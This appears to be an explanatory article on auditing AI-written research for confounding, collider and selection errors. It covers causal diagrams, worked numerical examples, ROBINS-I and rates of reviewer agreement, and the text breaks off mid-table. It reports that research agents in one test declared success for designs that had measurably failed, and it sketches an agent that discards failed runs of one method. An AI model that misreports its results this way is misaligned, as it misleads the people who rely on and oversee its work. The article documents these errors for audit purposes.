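# Auditing AI-Automated Research for Confounding, Collider and Selection Errors

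## Three causal errors and where AI research can make them

In AI-automated research, an AI system chooses the analysis or experiment, carries it out and writes the conclusion, with little or no human intervention. These systems, called research agents, are language models that plan, run code and report results over many steps. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) notes that agents already survey literature, propose hypotheses, run machine-learning experiments and write papers. Given a question and some data, an agent typically picks the records to use, decides which variables go into the model, writes and runs the code, and writes up the results.

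Much of the prose in AI-automated research makes causal claims, such as that a drug shortens an illness or that a training method makes a model more truthful. To count how often a classic causal error led an AI system to conclude that X causes Y, we need to define each error. In confounding, X and Y share a cause that the analysis did not account for. In collider adjustment, the analysis held fixed something that X and Y both influence. In selection bias, units entered the analysis, or stayed in it, for reasons related to X and Y. Re-running the code will not expose these errors, because the script runs and the arithmetic is correct.

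### Causal effects and causal diagrams

People who carry matches get lung cancer more often than people who don't, because smokers carry matches and smoking causes lung cancer. Taking the matches away would not prevent any cancers. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) uses this case to distinguish an association, which can be observed in the data, from a causal effect, which is how the outcome would change if someone intervened to change the exposure.

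*Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) defines causal effects formally. Each variable has an equation that gives its value as a function of its direct causes and an independent random disturbance. Intervening to set X to x means replacing the equation for X with X = x and leaving the other equations unchanged. The causal effect of X on Y, now usually written P(y | do(x)), is the distribution of Y in the altered system. In contrast, P(y | x) is the distribution of Y among units that happened to have X = x. If X is carrying matches and Y is cancer, P(y | x) differs between carriers and non-carriers, but P(y | do(x)) is the same whether the intervention makes people carry matches or stops them.

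A causal diagram, technically called a directed acyclic graph, shows such a system without the details of its equations. Each variable is a point, an arrow runs from each cause to each of its direct effects, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because drawing an arrow from matches to cancer only allows for a possible effect, while leaving it out assumes there is none.

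Associations travel along the paths of a diagram, and Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, build every path from three pieces:

- In a chain, X → Z → Y, the variable Z is a mediator: X affects Y through it. Conditioning on Z blocks the path.
- In a fork, X ← Z → Y, the variable Z is a common cause, and it makes X and Y move together even if neither affects the other. Conditioning on Z blocks this path too.
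- In a collider, X → Z ← Y, the variable Z is a common effect. The path carries no association until someone conditions on Z, or on something Z causes, and then it does.

"Conditioning" on Z can mean splitting the data by Z, entering Z in a regression, or keeping only the rows with one value of Z, and these operations look quite different in code. Hernán and colleagues stress that associations from forks and conditioned colliders, unlike chance associations, do not shrink as the sample grows. An agent that responds to a doubtful result by fetching ten times more data may therefore get the same wrong answer with a narrower margin of error.

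### Confounding: a treatment that appears to harm

Suppose doctors gave a treatment mostly to the sickest patients. Of the 1,000 patients who received it, 800 were severe cases, compared with 200 of the 1,000 who did not.

| | Treated: recovered | Untreated: recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 320 of 800 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Mild cases | 180 of 200 (90%) | 640 of 800 (80%) |
| All patients | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |

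The treatment raises recovery by 10 points in both severe and mild cases, but the bottom row shows treated patients recovering 20 points less often. Severity is a common cause of the exposure and the outcome because it led doctors to treat and lowered the chance of recovery.

Pearl's back-door rule tells an analyst which variables to hold fixed. Look for every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow pointing into X; these "back-door" paths carry association that X did not cause. A set of variables Z is a valid adjustment set if it blocks all of them and contains nothing that X affects. The causal effect then follows from the observed data:

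P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The formula averages the outcome rates among units with exposure x across the levels of z, weighting each level by its share of the whole population. Here, half of the 2,000 patients have severe cases. Treating everyone would give a recovery rate of 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65%, and treating no one would give 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%. The difference is 10 percentage points, the same as the table shows within each group.

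The crude comparison is wrong because it weights the rates by P(z | x), whereas the formula weights them by P(z). It puts 80% of the weight on severe cases when averaging the treated rates, but only 20% when averaging the untreated rates. Assigning treatment by coin toss would make the two sets of weights equal, apart from chance, which is why randomisation removes confounding even by causes that nobody measured. Without randomisation, the formula works only if the analyst has measured a sufficient Z and each level of Z contains both treated and untreated units.

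Statisticians call a reversal like this Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives a real example from early Covid-19 data, in which the share of known cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group.

### Colliders: a false trade-off between rigour and novelty

Suppose that half of 1,000 papers are rigorous, half are novel, and the two qualities are independent, so each of the four combinations has 250 papers. If journals publish every paper with at least one of these qualities, they publish 750.

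Of the 750 published papers, 500 are rigorous, and 250 of those (50%) are novel. The other 250 published papers are not rigorous, and all of them are novel because journals rejected papers that were neither rigorous nor novel. Someone who studies only the published papers would therefore find novelty 50 percentage points less common among rigorous papers and might conclude that rigour reduces originality, even though there is no such gap among all 1,000 papers.

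Publication is the collider here. If we know that a paper was published and then learn that it lacks rigour, we can infer that something else must have got it published. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) shows the same effect with two fair coins, whose outcomes are independent until we learn that at least one came up tails.

*Collider stratification bias II* reports that the size of the bias depends on the structure, the strength of the relationships and how common the variables are. The bias may be small in many cases, but it can also reverse an effect. The publication example is extreme because the journals' rule has no exceptions. An auditor who finds a collider in an analysis has reason to doubt the estimate, but still has to ask whether the bias could be large enough to matter.

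### Why "control for everything" fails

A researcher who has been misled by confounding may decide to adjust for every variable in the dataset. Cinelli and colleagues trace this habit partly to textbooks that warn about omitting variables but say little about variables that are harmful to adjust for. Adjusting for everything removes confounding by the common causes in the dataset, but it also creates collider bias if the dataset contains a common effect.

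*The causal foundations of applied probability and statistics* (2020) expresses confounding bias as the unconditional association minus the conditional one, and collider bias as the conditional association minus the unconditional one. For the patients, the confounding bias is −20 − (+10) = −30 points, which adjustment removes. For the papers, the collider bias is −50 − 0 = −50 points, which adjustment introduces.

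Adjusting for a mediator is another error. Pearl's 1995 paper opens with farmers who fumigate their soil to kill eelworms and so grow more oats. An analyst who adjusts for the eelworm count after fumigation compares fumigated and unfumigated plots with equally many worms, which removes the benefit of killing them. Adjusting for the count before fumigation, however, blocks one confounding path, because farmers decide whether to fumigate partly based on last year's worms, which also predict this year's. An analyst can't decide whether to include "eelworms" from the variable's name alone, but knowing when the worms were counted helps a good deal.

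Holding a mediator fixed is legitimate when the question is about the direct effect, the part of X's influence that does not pass through the mediator. But if an unmeasured factor affects both the mediator and the outcome, the mediator is also a collider, and conditioning on it creates a false association.

The birth-weight paradox shows how badly this can mislead. Infants of smokers die more often than infants of non-smokers, but among infants of low birth weight, they die less often. Cinelli and colleagues offer a more plausible explanation than smoking protecting these infants. Smoking lowers birth weight, but so do birth defects and malnutrition. If a low-weight infant's mother did not smoke, something else must have caused the low weight, and that cause may be deadlier. Splitting the data by birth weight therefore compares smokers' low-weight infants with an unusually sick group.

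### What the data cannot settle

Even an agent with strong statistical skills often cannot tell from the data alone which variables to adjust for, as the patient table shows. Suppose the figures were the same, but doctors had assigned the treatment by coin toss and recorded severity a week later. Severity would then be a mediator, because the treatment would have changed it, with 80% of treated patients becoming severe cases compared with 20% of untreated patients. The correct comparison would be the bottom row, where the treatment lowers recovery by 20 points. The same table can therefore support opposite advice, depending on when severity was measured. Pearl's 2013 paper shows this more generally, using several diagrams that can each generate exactly the same data but call for different answers.

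*Causal inference is not just a statistics problem* (D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett, 2023) illustrates this difficulty with four simulated teaching datasets. Each has 100 points, with an exposure X, an outcome Y and a third variable Z. The datasets differ only in the causal role of Z. In all four, a straight-line fit of Y on X has a slope of 1, and the correlation between X and Z is 0.7.

| Role of Z | Estimate without Z | Estimate adjusting for Z | Correct effect of X |
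|---|---|---|---|
| Collider | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Confounder | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Mediator | 1 | 0.00 | 1 in total, 0 direct |
| M-bias | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

In the top two rows, adding Z cuts the estimate roughly in half, and an analyst who watches the coefficient move might attribute both changes to confounding. That would be correct for the confounder, where Y = 0.5X + Z plus noise and Z accounts for half of the crude slope, but not for the collider, where the crude slope was already correct.

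Colliders and mediators of this sort come after the exposure, so adjusting only for variables measured before the exposure excludes them. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues applied this rule to versions of the datasets with repeated measurements, and it gave the correct total effect in every case except M-bias.

M-bias is named for the shape of its diagram, in which one unmeasured factor causes X and Z, and another causes Y and Z. Z can come before both X and Y and still be a collider. For example, friendship can be the collider in a study of whether civic engagement spreads from one person to another. The study may look only at pairs of friends, but the personal traits that made them friends may also affect each one's engagement.

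Methodologists disagree about how seriously to take M-bias. Donald Rubin and Paul Rosenbaum advised adjusting for pre-treatment variables generally, while Pearl warned that doing so can create bias. *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?* (2014), which analyses the dispute mathematically, cites simulations in which M-bias is small in many realistic settings, and D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues report the view that its pure form is very rare. Adjusting for everything measured before the exposure is therefore a decent default for an agent that knows little about the subject, but it does nothing about unrecorded confounders and works only if the agent knows when each measurement was taken.

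### Selection, with and without a collider

The rigour example restricted the analysis to published papers. The same false trade-off appears if an analyst keeps all 1,000 papers and includes "published" as a variable in a regression. The unpublished papers all lack both qualities, so there is nothing to compare among them, and the estimate comes entirely from the published ones.

Epidemiologists disagree about what to call collider and selection errors. Hernán and colleagues proposed "selection bias" for any bias that comes from conditioning on a common effect, and kept "confounding" for bias from common causes. *Selection Bias Requires Selection* (2024) objects that including a collider in a regression does not select anyone, and would class that error as a form of overadjustment. The usage is still shifting, as Lu, Howe and colleagues describe in *The evolution of selection bias in the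 recent epidemiologic literature* (2025). The narrower usage is more practical for an audit because the two errors need different repairs. An analyst can undo collider adjustment by removing the collider and rerunning the model, but undoing selection requires the missing units or good information about why they are missing.

Selection can also bias a randomised experiment, because randomisation doesn't protect against bias from participants leaving afterwards. Hernán and colleagues describe a trial of antiretroviral therapy in HIV patients. Some patients leave because of the drug's side effects, and others because of severe immune damage. A treated patient who stays despite the side effects is therefore likely to have started with less immune damage, and so to have a lower risk of AIDS. Among those who remain, the drug looks protective even if it has no effect on AIDS.

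Selection bias can occur without a collider. Suppose a drug raises recovery by 20 points in mild cases and has no effect in severe ones, and half of all patients are mild. The average effect is 10 points. A well-run randomised trial that enrols only mild patients will find an effect of 20 points, which is correct for the people enrolled but twice the average effect for all patients. *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* (Mathur and Shpitser, 2024) builds on a distinction between type 1 selection bias, where the estimate is wrong even for the selected sample, and type 2, where it is right for the sample but wrong for the population. Type 2 can arise when selection depends on something that changes the size of the effect.

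*Invited Commentary* (2017), a short paper on selection bias without colliders, includes a non-null effect of the exposure among the conditions for this bias. If the drug helped nobody, a trial of mild cases would also find no effect. Collider selection can produce an association even when there is no effect, as it did with rigour and novelty.

Mathur and Shpitser add a complication for exposures that change who is in the sample. For example, a company might test flexible hours on its current staff and count their sick days. If flexible hours also persuade people with chronic illnesses to stay, "the effect among employees" could mean the effect on today's staff or the difference between the workforces the company would have with and without flexible hours, which would include different people. A paper that reports a single number without specifying which one it estimates leaves its claim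 undefined.

### Where a research agent can go wrong

**Choosing the sample.** An agent seldom collects its own human data, so it inherits any selection that happened before it downloaded the file. In *Collider scope*, Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) argue that both volunteering for a large cohort study and dropping out of it can amount to conditioning on a collider. The agent may then select again without noticing, because deleting every row with a missing value takes only one line of code. Mathur and Shpitser list this "complete-case" analysis among the ways that selection bias arises after data collection.

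*CausalGame*, a test in which agents design drones, deliberately includes selection bias by showing the agent component damage only on drones that came back. In one scenario, a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone, so bad weather that breaks the antenna improves the drone's chances. An agent that sees many broken antennas among the survivors and decides to strengthen them makes the drone less likely to survive.

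**Choosing the adjustment set.** Machine-learning practitioners look for variables that improve prediction, but D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues warn that selection methods designed for prediction are often unsuitable for causal questions. In their collider dataset, the collider Z has a correlation of about 0.8 with the outcome, so a search for good predictors would probably select it. Knowledge of how the data were generated is a better guide, and an agent has to get it from documentation, its training or the column names.

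Column names are a risky source of causal assumptions. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, gave models identical data on a drink and its health effects and changed only the brand, from "HealthPlus" to "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called the drink beneficial under the first name and harmful under the second, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial every time, even when it was harmful. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the result doesn't indicate current error rates, but names could similarly mislead any agent that needs outside knowledge to choose an adjustment set.

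**Discarding runs.** In machine-learning research the units of analysis are often training runs that the agent launched itself and may well have randomised. Suppose an agent compares methods A and B over 100 runs each. Half the runs of each method start from an easy random initialisation and score 80, and the other half start from a hard one and score 60. The method makes no difference to the score. But method A produces spikes in the training curve on hard starts, and the agent discards those runs as broken. The remaining A runs average 80 and the B runs average 70. Method and starting point both influenced which runs survived, just as side effects and immune damage both influenced who stayed in the HIV trial. If the paper reports only the surviving runs, a reader can't see the problem without the trace, which is the stored record of the agent's code, logs and abandoned results.

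**Wording the conclusion.** In the first example, an agent could correctly report that treated patients among the 2,000 recovered less often than untreated patients, but use the same analysis to make the false claim that the treatment reduces recovery. An agent can also state a direct effect as if it were the total effect, or apply a result from mild cases to all patients. Sometimes an agent's conclusion doesn't match its own results. Chen and colleagues recorded 39 sessions in which agents declared success for drone designs whose measured survival was well below the threshold for winning. An audit should count this misreporting separately from confounding, collider adjustment and selection bias.

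## How epidemiologists classify bias, and what an audit would record

To count causal errors in AI-written papers, auditors need categories that they would all apply in the same way. Epidemiologists have worked on this problem for decades with research done by people. They first named individual biases, later grouped them by causal structure, and now have a standard form for judging a study's results.

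### From named biases to causal structures

In 1946 the statistician Joseph Berkson pointed out that two diseases that are unrelated in the population can be associated among hospital inpatients if each makes admission more likely. Hernán and colleagues explain this as collider bias, with admission as the collider.

The same problem can arise when researchers compare people who have a disease with controls who don't. Suppose they want to know whether postmenopausal oestrogen causes heart attacks, and they recruit many of their controls from women with hip fractures. Oestrogen protects against hip fractures, so unusually few of these controls will be taking it. Oestrogen will then appear to cause heart attacks even if it has no effect on them.

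Researchers went on to name many more biases, and in 1979 David Sackett, a founder of evidence-based medicine, published a catalogue of dozens, arranged by the stage of research at which they arise. A list like this helps someone planning a study, but it is awkward for counting errors because one name can cover different problems. Hernán and colleagues give the example of "healthy worker bias". Some epidemiologists use the term for confounding in comparisons between factory workers and the general population, where good health both helps people get the job and keeps them alive. Others use it for selection bias in studies of a workplace chemical that include only people still at work, where both the chemical and poor health may have made others leave. Adjusting for health at hiring may not remove this selection bias.

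Volunteer bias, non-response and loss to follow-up count as selection bias under Hernán and colleagues' structural definitions. Their scheme also includes reverse causation, as when researchers measure a blood marker after a cancer has already changed it. An audit of confounding, collider and selection errors should record reverse causation separately.

Under an older definition, selection bias is present when an association differs between the people selected and everyone eligible. *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias* (2020) argues that this definition gives little or no guidance on finding or controlling the bias. An auditor using the structural approach looks for a collider in how the sample was formed.

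### Target trials and immortal time

In a well-run randomised trial, researchers confirm that a patient is eligible, assign a treatment and begin follow-up at almost the same moment, called time zero. An analyst working from old medical records has to choose the time of each step afterwards, and can easily choose times that don't match.

Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, recommend planning the analysis as an imitation of a target trial, the hypothetical randomised trial that would answer the question. The analyst first writes the trial's protocol, including who is eligible, which treatment strategies it compares, when follow-up starts and what counts as the outcome. The analyst then matches each part of the protocol to the records. This exposes mismatched timing, though it doesn't remove confounding.

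One of their examples is a study of surgery for lung cancer in elderly people. Surgery takes time to arrange, so the study allowed patients six months from diagnosis to have it. On the day of diagnosis, the records can't show which patients belong in the surgery group. An analyst might look ahead and put everyone who eventually had surgery in that group.

Suppose 1,000 patients plan to have surgery six months after diagnosis, 1,000 similar patients plan not to, and the surgery has no effect on survival. In both groups, 20% die in the first six months, and 25% of the survivors die in the next six.

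| | Deaths within a year, grouped by plan | Deaths within a year, grouped by surgery received |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 200 of 800 (25%) |
| No surgery | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 600 of 1,200 (50%) |

In the right-hand column, a useless operation appears to halve the risk of death because the 200 patients who died while waiting for surgery have moved into the "no surgery" group. Everyone left in the surgery group had to survive six months to get there, a period epidemiologists call immortal time.

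Hansford and colleagues describe a repair called clone-censor-weight. In this example, the analyst enters each of the 2,000 patients twice, once under each strategy, so the 400 early deaths count under both. At six months, the analyst drops every copy whose strategy doesn't match what the patient did. That leaves 800 of the 1,600 surviving copies under each strategy, and each gets a weight of two to represent a dropped copy as well as itself. A quarter of the remaining copies die, which adds 400 weighted deaths to the 400 early ones. Each strategy has 800 deaths among 2,000, the correct 40%. With real patients, the weights also have to account for whatever influenced who had surgery.

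In *A structural description of biases that generate immortal time* (2024), Hernán and his co-authors argue that selection or misclassification generates the immortal time and leads to the bias, although the term "immortal time bias" suggests that the time itself is the cause. The surgery example involves misclassification, because patients who died waiting ended up in the wrong group.

Selection produces immortal time when an analyst applies an eligibility rule after follow-up has begun. Hansford and colleagues cite a study that compared patients who had one knee replaced with patients who had both replaced in two operations. It included only patients who supplied data 12 months after surgery, so everyone in the analysis had survived the year and stayed in the study. The result will be biased if the type of operation affects who responds and a factor such as persistent pain affects both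 response and recovery.

Starting follow-up too late can also reverse a finding. An observational study found less heart disease among women already taking hormone therapy than among women who weren't. A later randomised trial found that starting the therapy increased the risk. Other researchers found a similar increase when they reanalysed the observational data, comparing women who started therapy with women who didn't. Hansford and colleagues explain that women susceptible to the therapy's harms were less likely to be among the long-term users in the original study.

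Research agents could make the same mistakes with training runs. Suppose an agent lowers the learning rate halfway through some runs and then compares them with all the others. A run that crashes before the halfway point is counted as a failure of the unchanged learning rate, even if the agent had planned to lower the rate in that run.

Epidemiologists have not always agreed on how to classify immortal time bias. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* notes that earlier diagrams classed it as misclassification, selection bias or collider bias. An audit could count a late eligibility rule as selection bias and record misclassified groups as a separate timing error, provided the auditors settle on this classification before reading any papers.

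### How ROBINS-I reaches a judgement

ROBINS-I (Risk Of Bias In Non-randomised Studies of Interventions) is a form for judging whether bias could have materially changed a result. Its main users are researchers who review and combine published studies. Cochrane's *Version 2 of the ROBINS-I tool to assess risk of bias* (2025) lists immortal time among the issues missing from the 2016 original.

*The Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies* (Sterne, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current draft method for assessing follow-up studies. Before assessing any study, reviewers use their knowledge of the subject to list the important confounders. They then choose one numerical result to assess, because an unadjusted estimate and an adjusted one from the same study can carry very different risks of bias. Next, they identify the target trial that the analysis was imitating. If the researchers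 did not try to control for confounding, and the potential for confounding is large enough, reviewers can stop there and judge the result to be at critical risk of bias.

Otherwise, reviewers answer a series of "signalling questions" in six domains. The usual answers are yes, probably yes, probably no, no and no information. For some questions, they also say whether a problem is likely to be substantial. An algorithm turns the answers into a proposed judgement of low, moderate, serious or critical risk, which the reviewers can override if they give a reason.

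| Domain | What reviewers check | What affects the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding | Did the analysis control for the important confounders and measure them well? Did it adjust for anything the intervention could have changed? | Omitting a confounder that probably matters raises the risk. So does finding an association in a "negative control" analysis, where there should be none. |
| Classification of interventions | Could the analyst tell the groups apart when follow-up began? Did knowledge of the outcome influence the grouping? | The risk is lower if nearly all outcomes came after the groups could be told apart, or if the analysis used a method such as cloning. |
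| Selection of participants | Did follow-up begin with the intervention? Did inclusion depend on anything that happened later? | The risk rises if inclusion is related to both intervention and outcome. A suitable correction lowers it. |
| Missing data | Are the data complete for nearly everyone? If not, is the missingness related to the outcome? | Variables in the model may explain the missingness, or the analyst may have filled the gaps by a sound method. |
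| Measurement of the outcome | Could measurement have differed between groups? Did assessors know who received what? | Knowledge of the treatment can influence a pain score but is unlikely to influence a count of deaths. |
| Selection of the reported result | Does the result follow a plan made before the researchers saw the outcomes? | Signs that someone picked it from several outcomes, analyses or subgroups raise the risk. |

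The questions in the selection domain build on one another. For example, many studies of folic acid and neural tube defects included only babies born alive. A reviewer would first note that live birth comes after the mother starts taking folic acid, then that live birth is related to taking folic acid and that the defects influence it. The reviewer then checks whether the analysis corrected for the selection, for example by weighting. If it didn't, a sensitivity analysis might still show that the likely impact was minimal. Otherwise, the reviewer rates the risk of bias as critical if the bias is severe enough to keep the result out of a pooled estimate, and as serious if it isn't.

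Except in very rare cases, the best rating an observational result can receive in the confounding domain is "low" with a stated exception for uncontrolled confounding. The domain also has a separate version for studies that follow changes in treatment over time. For example, a falling immune-cell count in HIV patients may prompt doctors to start a drug that then changes the count. Adjusting for the count in an ordinary regression is likely to bias the estimate, so reviewers check for methods designed for this situation.

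A result's overall rating is normally that of its worst domain. Reviewers can go higher if several problems are likely to compound one another.

ROBINS-I needs changes before an audit can use it to count errors. Its confounding domain covers both failing to adjust for a common cause and wrongly adjusting for a collider, so a "serious" rating could refer to either mistake. Selection problems are split between the selection and missing-data domains. The form also treats differences between the study's population and the wider population of interest as a matter of generalisability, not bias. A sound trial in mild cases could therefore get a good rating even if the paper applied the result to all patients. Finally, a "serious" rating indicates concern about a result but does not establish that it is wrong.

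### An audit form for AI-written research

An audit can keep ROBINS-I's most useful features, such as judging one result at a time and listing confounders in advance, and also record the causal structure of each error. The form below uses the earlier example of an agent that compared two training methods and discarded runs with spikes in the training curve.

| Field | What the auditor records | Entry for this paper |
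|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | The exact sentence and its location | "Method A raises the score by 10 points" (abstract) |
| Effect | Exposure, comparison, outcome and population; total or direct effect | Using A instead of B; final score; all starting points; total effect |
| Assumed diagram | The arrows the analysis relies on, and whether the agent stated or the auditor inferred them | Inferred: method → spikes ← starting point → score |
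| Adjustment | Each variable held fixed, and when the agent measured it | None |
| Sample | How units became eligible, and when assignment and follow-up began | 100 runs of each method, randomised before training |
| Discards | Missing rows, abandoned runs and unreported analyses | 50 runs of A and none of B, found in the trace |
| Reach of the conclusion | Any claim that goes beyond the design | The claim covers all runs, but the analysis covers only those kept |
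| Verdict | Type of error, and the result after correction | Selection bias; both methods average 70 once the discarded runs are restored |

The auditor should record the effect being estimated before judging the adjustment set, because total and direct effects require different sets. The causal diagram is the hardest field to complete when the agent never stated one. Two auditors may reasonably infer different arrows, so the form should record their reasons and any disagreement.

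The trace gives auditors an advantage over most reviewers of human research. Sterne and colleagues note that detailed analysis plans are seldom available for observational studies, so reviewers often have to compare the methods and results sections for clues. A complete trace would show every analysis the agent ran, in order. If the trace is missing, the auditor should enter "no information" under discards rather than assume the agent discarded nothing.

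In the verdict, the auditor also has to distinguish errors from other problems. Observational studies can almost never rule out unmeasured confounding, so an audit that counted the possibility of it as an error would fail nearly all of them. A workable rule is to count an error when the auditor can name the variable or selection step, explain how it produces the bias, and argue that the bias is large enough to matter.

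The problem becomes an admitted limitation if the paper names it and words its conclusion accordingly. In the earlier patient example, the paper would note that doctors had treated the sickest patients and would not claim that the treatment did harm. If the abstract still says "the treatment reduces recovery" and a caveat appears only near the end, the auditor should count an error and note the caveat.

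Fabrication means reporting data or results that the agent never obtained. A coding fault means the script doesn't do what the agent intended, such as swapping the labels of two groups. The auditor can separate these from causal errors by asking whether the conclusion would still fail if every number were genuine and the code worked as intended. Some cases belong in two categories. If a faulty merge drops every patient who died, the coding fault has created selection bias, and the form should record both.

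### Three different error rates

People can use "error rate" for three quantities with different meanings:

- The **trap failure rate** is the share of tests containing a deliberate trap, such as a tempting collider, in which the agent makes the error.
- The **flawed-paper rate** is the share of papers in a defined population that contain at least one of the errors.
- The **changed-conclusion rate** is the share of papers in that population whose main conclusion changes once someone corrects the error.

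Suppose an agent writes 1,000 papers, and 300 of them involve data with a collider that it might wrongly adjust for. If it makes that error in 120 papers, and correcting it changes the main conclusion in 30, the agent's trap failure rate is 40% (120 of 300), its flawed-paper rate is 12% (120 of 1,000) and its changed-conclusion rate is 3% (30 of 1,000). A test made up entirely of traps can measure only the trap failure rate, because its designers decided how often the traps would appear.

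The flawed-paper rate also depends on how many claims each paper makes. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of containing an error, a paper with ten claims has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of containing at least one. Audits should therefore also report errors per claim, especially when comparing long papers with short ones.

Hansford and colleagues cite a finding about research done by humans, that more than 75% of 200 observational drug studies had at least one avoidable bias from mismatched timing. This figure doesn't measure how often the bias changed a study's conclusion. They also cite one ovarian cancer analysis in which correcting the timing did change the conclusion. The first analysis gave a hazard ratio of 0.56 for a form of chemotherapy, which means that the outcome occurred at 56% of the comparison group's rate. After correction the ratio was 1.12, with a 95% confidence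 interval of 0.96 to 1.28, so the apparent benefit had disappeared.

An auditor has to decide beforehand what counts as a changed conclusion, such as a reversal of direction, the loss of a clear effect or a change in size beyond a stated threshold. The auditor will have to record some papers as "unknown" because nobody can recover the units that selection removed.

### How often trained assessors agree

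Disagreement between reviewers limits how precise any such audit can be. Jeyaraman, Rabbani and colleagues (2020), in *Methodologically rigorous risk of bias tools for nonrandomized studies had low reliability*, tested the 2016 version of ROBINS-I on 44 studies. Two pairs of reviewers assessed each study, first individually and then by consensus within each pair. The researchers measured agreement with Gwet's coefficient, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. According to the GRADE Working Group's *Assessing the Reliability of Recently Developed Risk of Bias Tools* (2020), agreement on the overall rating was 0 within pairs and 0.07 between the pairs' consensus ratings. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience in assessing bias.

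The reviewers agreed more closely after receiving training and shorter guidance tailored to the topic. The GRADE Working Group's *Reliability of Risk of Bias Assessments of Non-randomized Studies Improves* (2021) reports that when they reassessed the same studies several weeks later, overall agreement rose from poor to fair within pairs and from poor to near perfect between pairs. "Fair" still means a coefficient of only 0.21 to 0.40, while "near perfect" starts at 0.81. Discussion within each pair evidently removed many differences between individuals. However, *Impact of training and guidance on the inter-rater and inter-consensus reliability*, by Jeyaraman, Robson and colleagues, found that agreement within pairs on the classification of interventions fell from moderate to slight.

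Saadi, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools*, looked at ordinary use instead. They found 171 studies that different review teams had independently rated with ROBINS-I for the same outcome. The teams gave the same overall rating 63% of the time. To allow for lucky matches, the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

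Kappa was 0.404, which means the teams achieved roughly 40% of the possible improvement over chance. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 38% agreement. In the domains most relevant to this kind of audit, agreement was 60.5% for confounding, 58.6% for selection and 54.9% for missing data.

Overall agreement between these teams, measured by Gwet's coefficient, was 0.53, far above the 0.07 between the untrained pairs. Saadi and colleagues suggest that reliability depends heavily on the studies, the topic and the reviewers, so an audit has to measure agreement on its own papers rather than rely on a figure from earlier work. All these results come from the 2016 version. Cochrane expects the new algorithms to make ratings more reliable, but reviewers can agree on a rating that is wrong.

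Careful assessment also takes time. In the training study, the average time to assess a study fell from 48 to 36 minutes after training, but Saadi and colleagues cite another in which reviewers needed up to seven hours at first and three after practice. At the faster rates from each, 200 papers would take between 120 and 600 hours, not counting time spent reading traces.

Auditors will probably agree more often on narrow questions, such as whether an analysis adjusted for a variable measured after the exposure, than on whether its overall risk of bias is "moderate" or "serious". They should practise on a shared set of papers, complete the form independently and publish their agreement for each field before resolving differences. If an audit compares two AI systems, or AI with human researchers, the same auditors should read both sets of papers without knowing who wrote which. Otherwise a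 gap of several percentage points could come from the auditors rather than the papers.

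## How often human researchers make these errors

If auditors found causal errors in 30% of AI-written papers, that rate would compare badly with a human rate of 5% but well with one of 60%. Reviewers of published research by humans have reported causal errors in anywhere from a quarter to four fifths of studies. Nearly all of these reviews come from medicine, and much of the evidence people cite for unreliable research doesn't concern causal errors.

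### Reproducible results can still be wrong

Large reproducibility projects mostly check the calculation, which would not catch the error in the earlier patient example, where rerunning the crude comparison gives the same 20-point gap and the same wrong answer about the treatment. For *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (2024), Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues organised teams to rerun 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. More than 85% of the papers reproduced fully, although the teams found coding errors in about a quarter. About 70% of the results held up when the teams varied the analyses. Varying the analyses comes closer to testing causal claims, because a result that disappears when a control variable is added may have been confounded. But the original result may also have been correct and the added variable a collider, and both cases count the same in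 a robustness score.

Other projects repeat experiments with new participants. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments and found a significant effect in the original direction in 13. Confounding is an unlikely explanation for the eight failures because the experiments used random assignment. Chance and selective publication are more likely explanations.

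In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker built on the language model GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Depending on the venue, 24% to 36% of papers had a mistake that might affect how readers interpret or use the results. The team checked 316 flagged items by hand and confirmed 263 of them (83%). They also planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker caught 60% of them.

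More than half of the flagged mistakes were mathematical, such as wrong formulas and invalid steps in proofs. Bianchi and colleagues also told the checker not to comment on experimental design. It could therefore flag nothing in a paper whose authors had discarded one method's failed runs and kept the other's.

### Design errors in published medical studies

Counting causal errors requires examining the design of each study. *Prevalence of Avoidable and Bias-Inflicting Methodological Pitfalls in Real-World Studies* (Bykov, Patorno et al., 2021) did this for drug studies that used US insurance claims. *Characteristics of non-randomised studies of drug treatments* (Yaacoub, Porcher et al.) reviewed a random sample from a wider range of drug studies. *Risk of bias in observational studies using routinely collected data* (Nguyen, Engleton et al., 2021) covered studies of drugs and other treatments,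 but only those in high-impact journals.

| Review | Studies | Who judged | Share with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bykov and colleagues | 75 studies of heart, diabetes and osteoporosis drugs, 2010–2019 | Two reviewers, with a nine-item questionnaire | Time-related bias 57%; loss of susceptible patients before follow-up 44%; wrong adjustment for later variables 41%; reverse causation 39%; at least one of these 81% |
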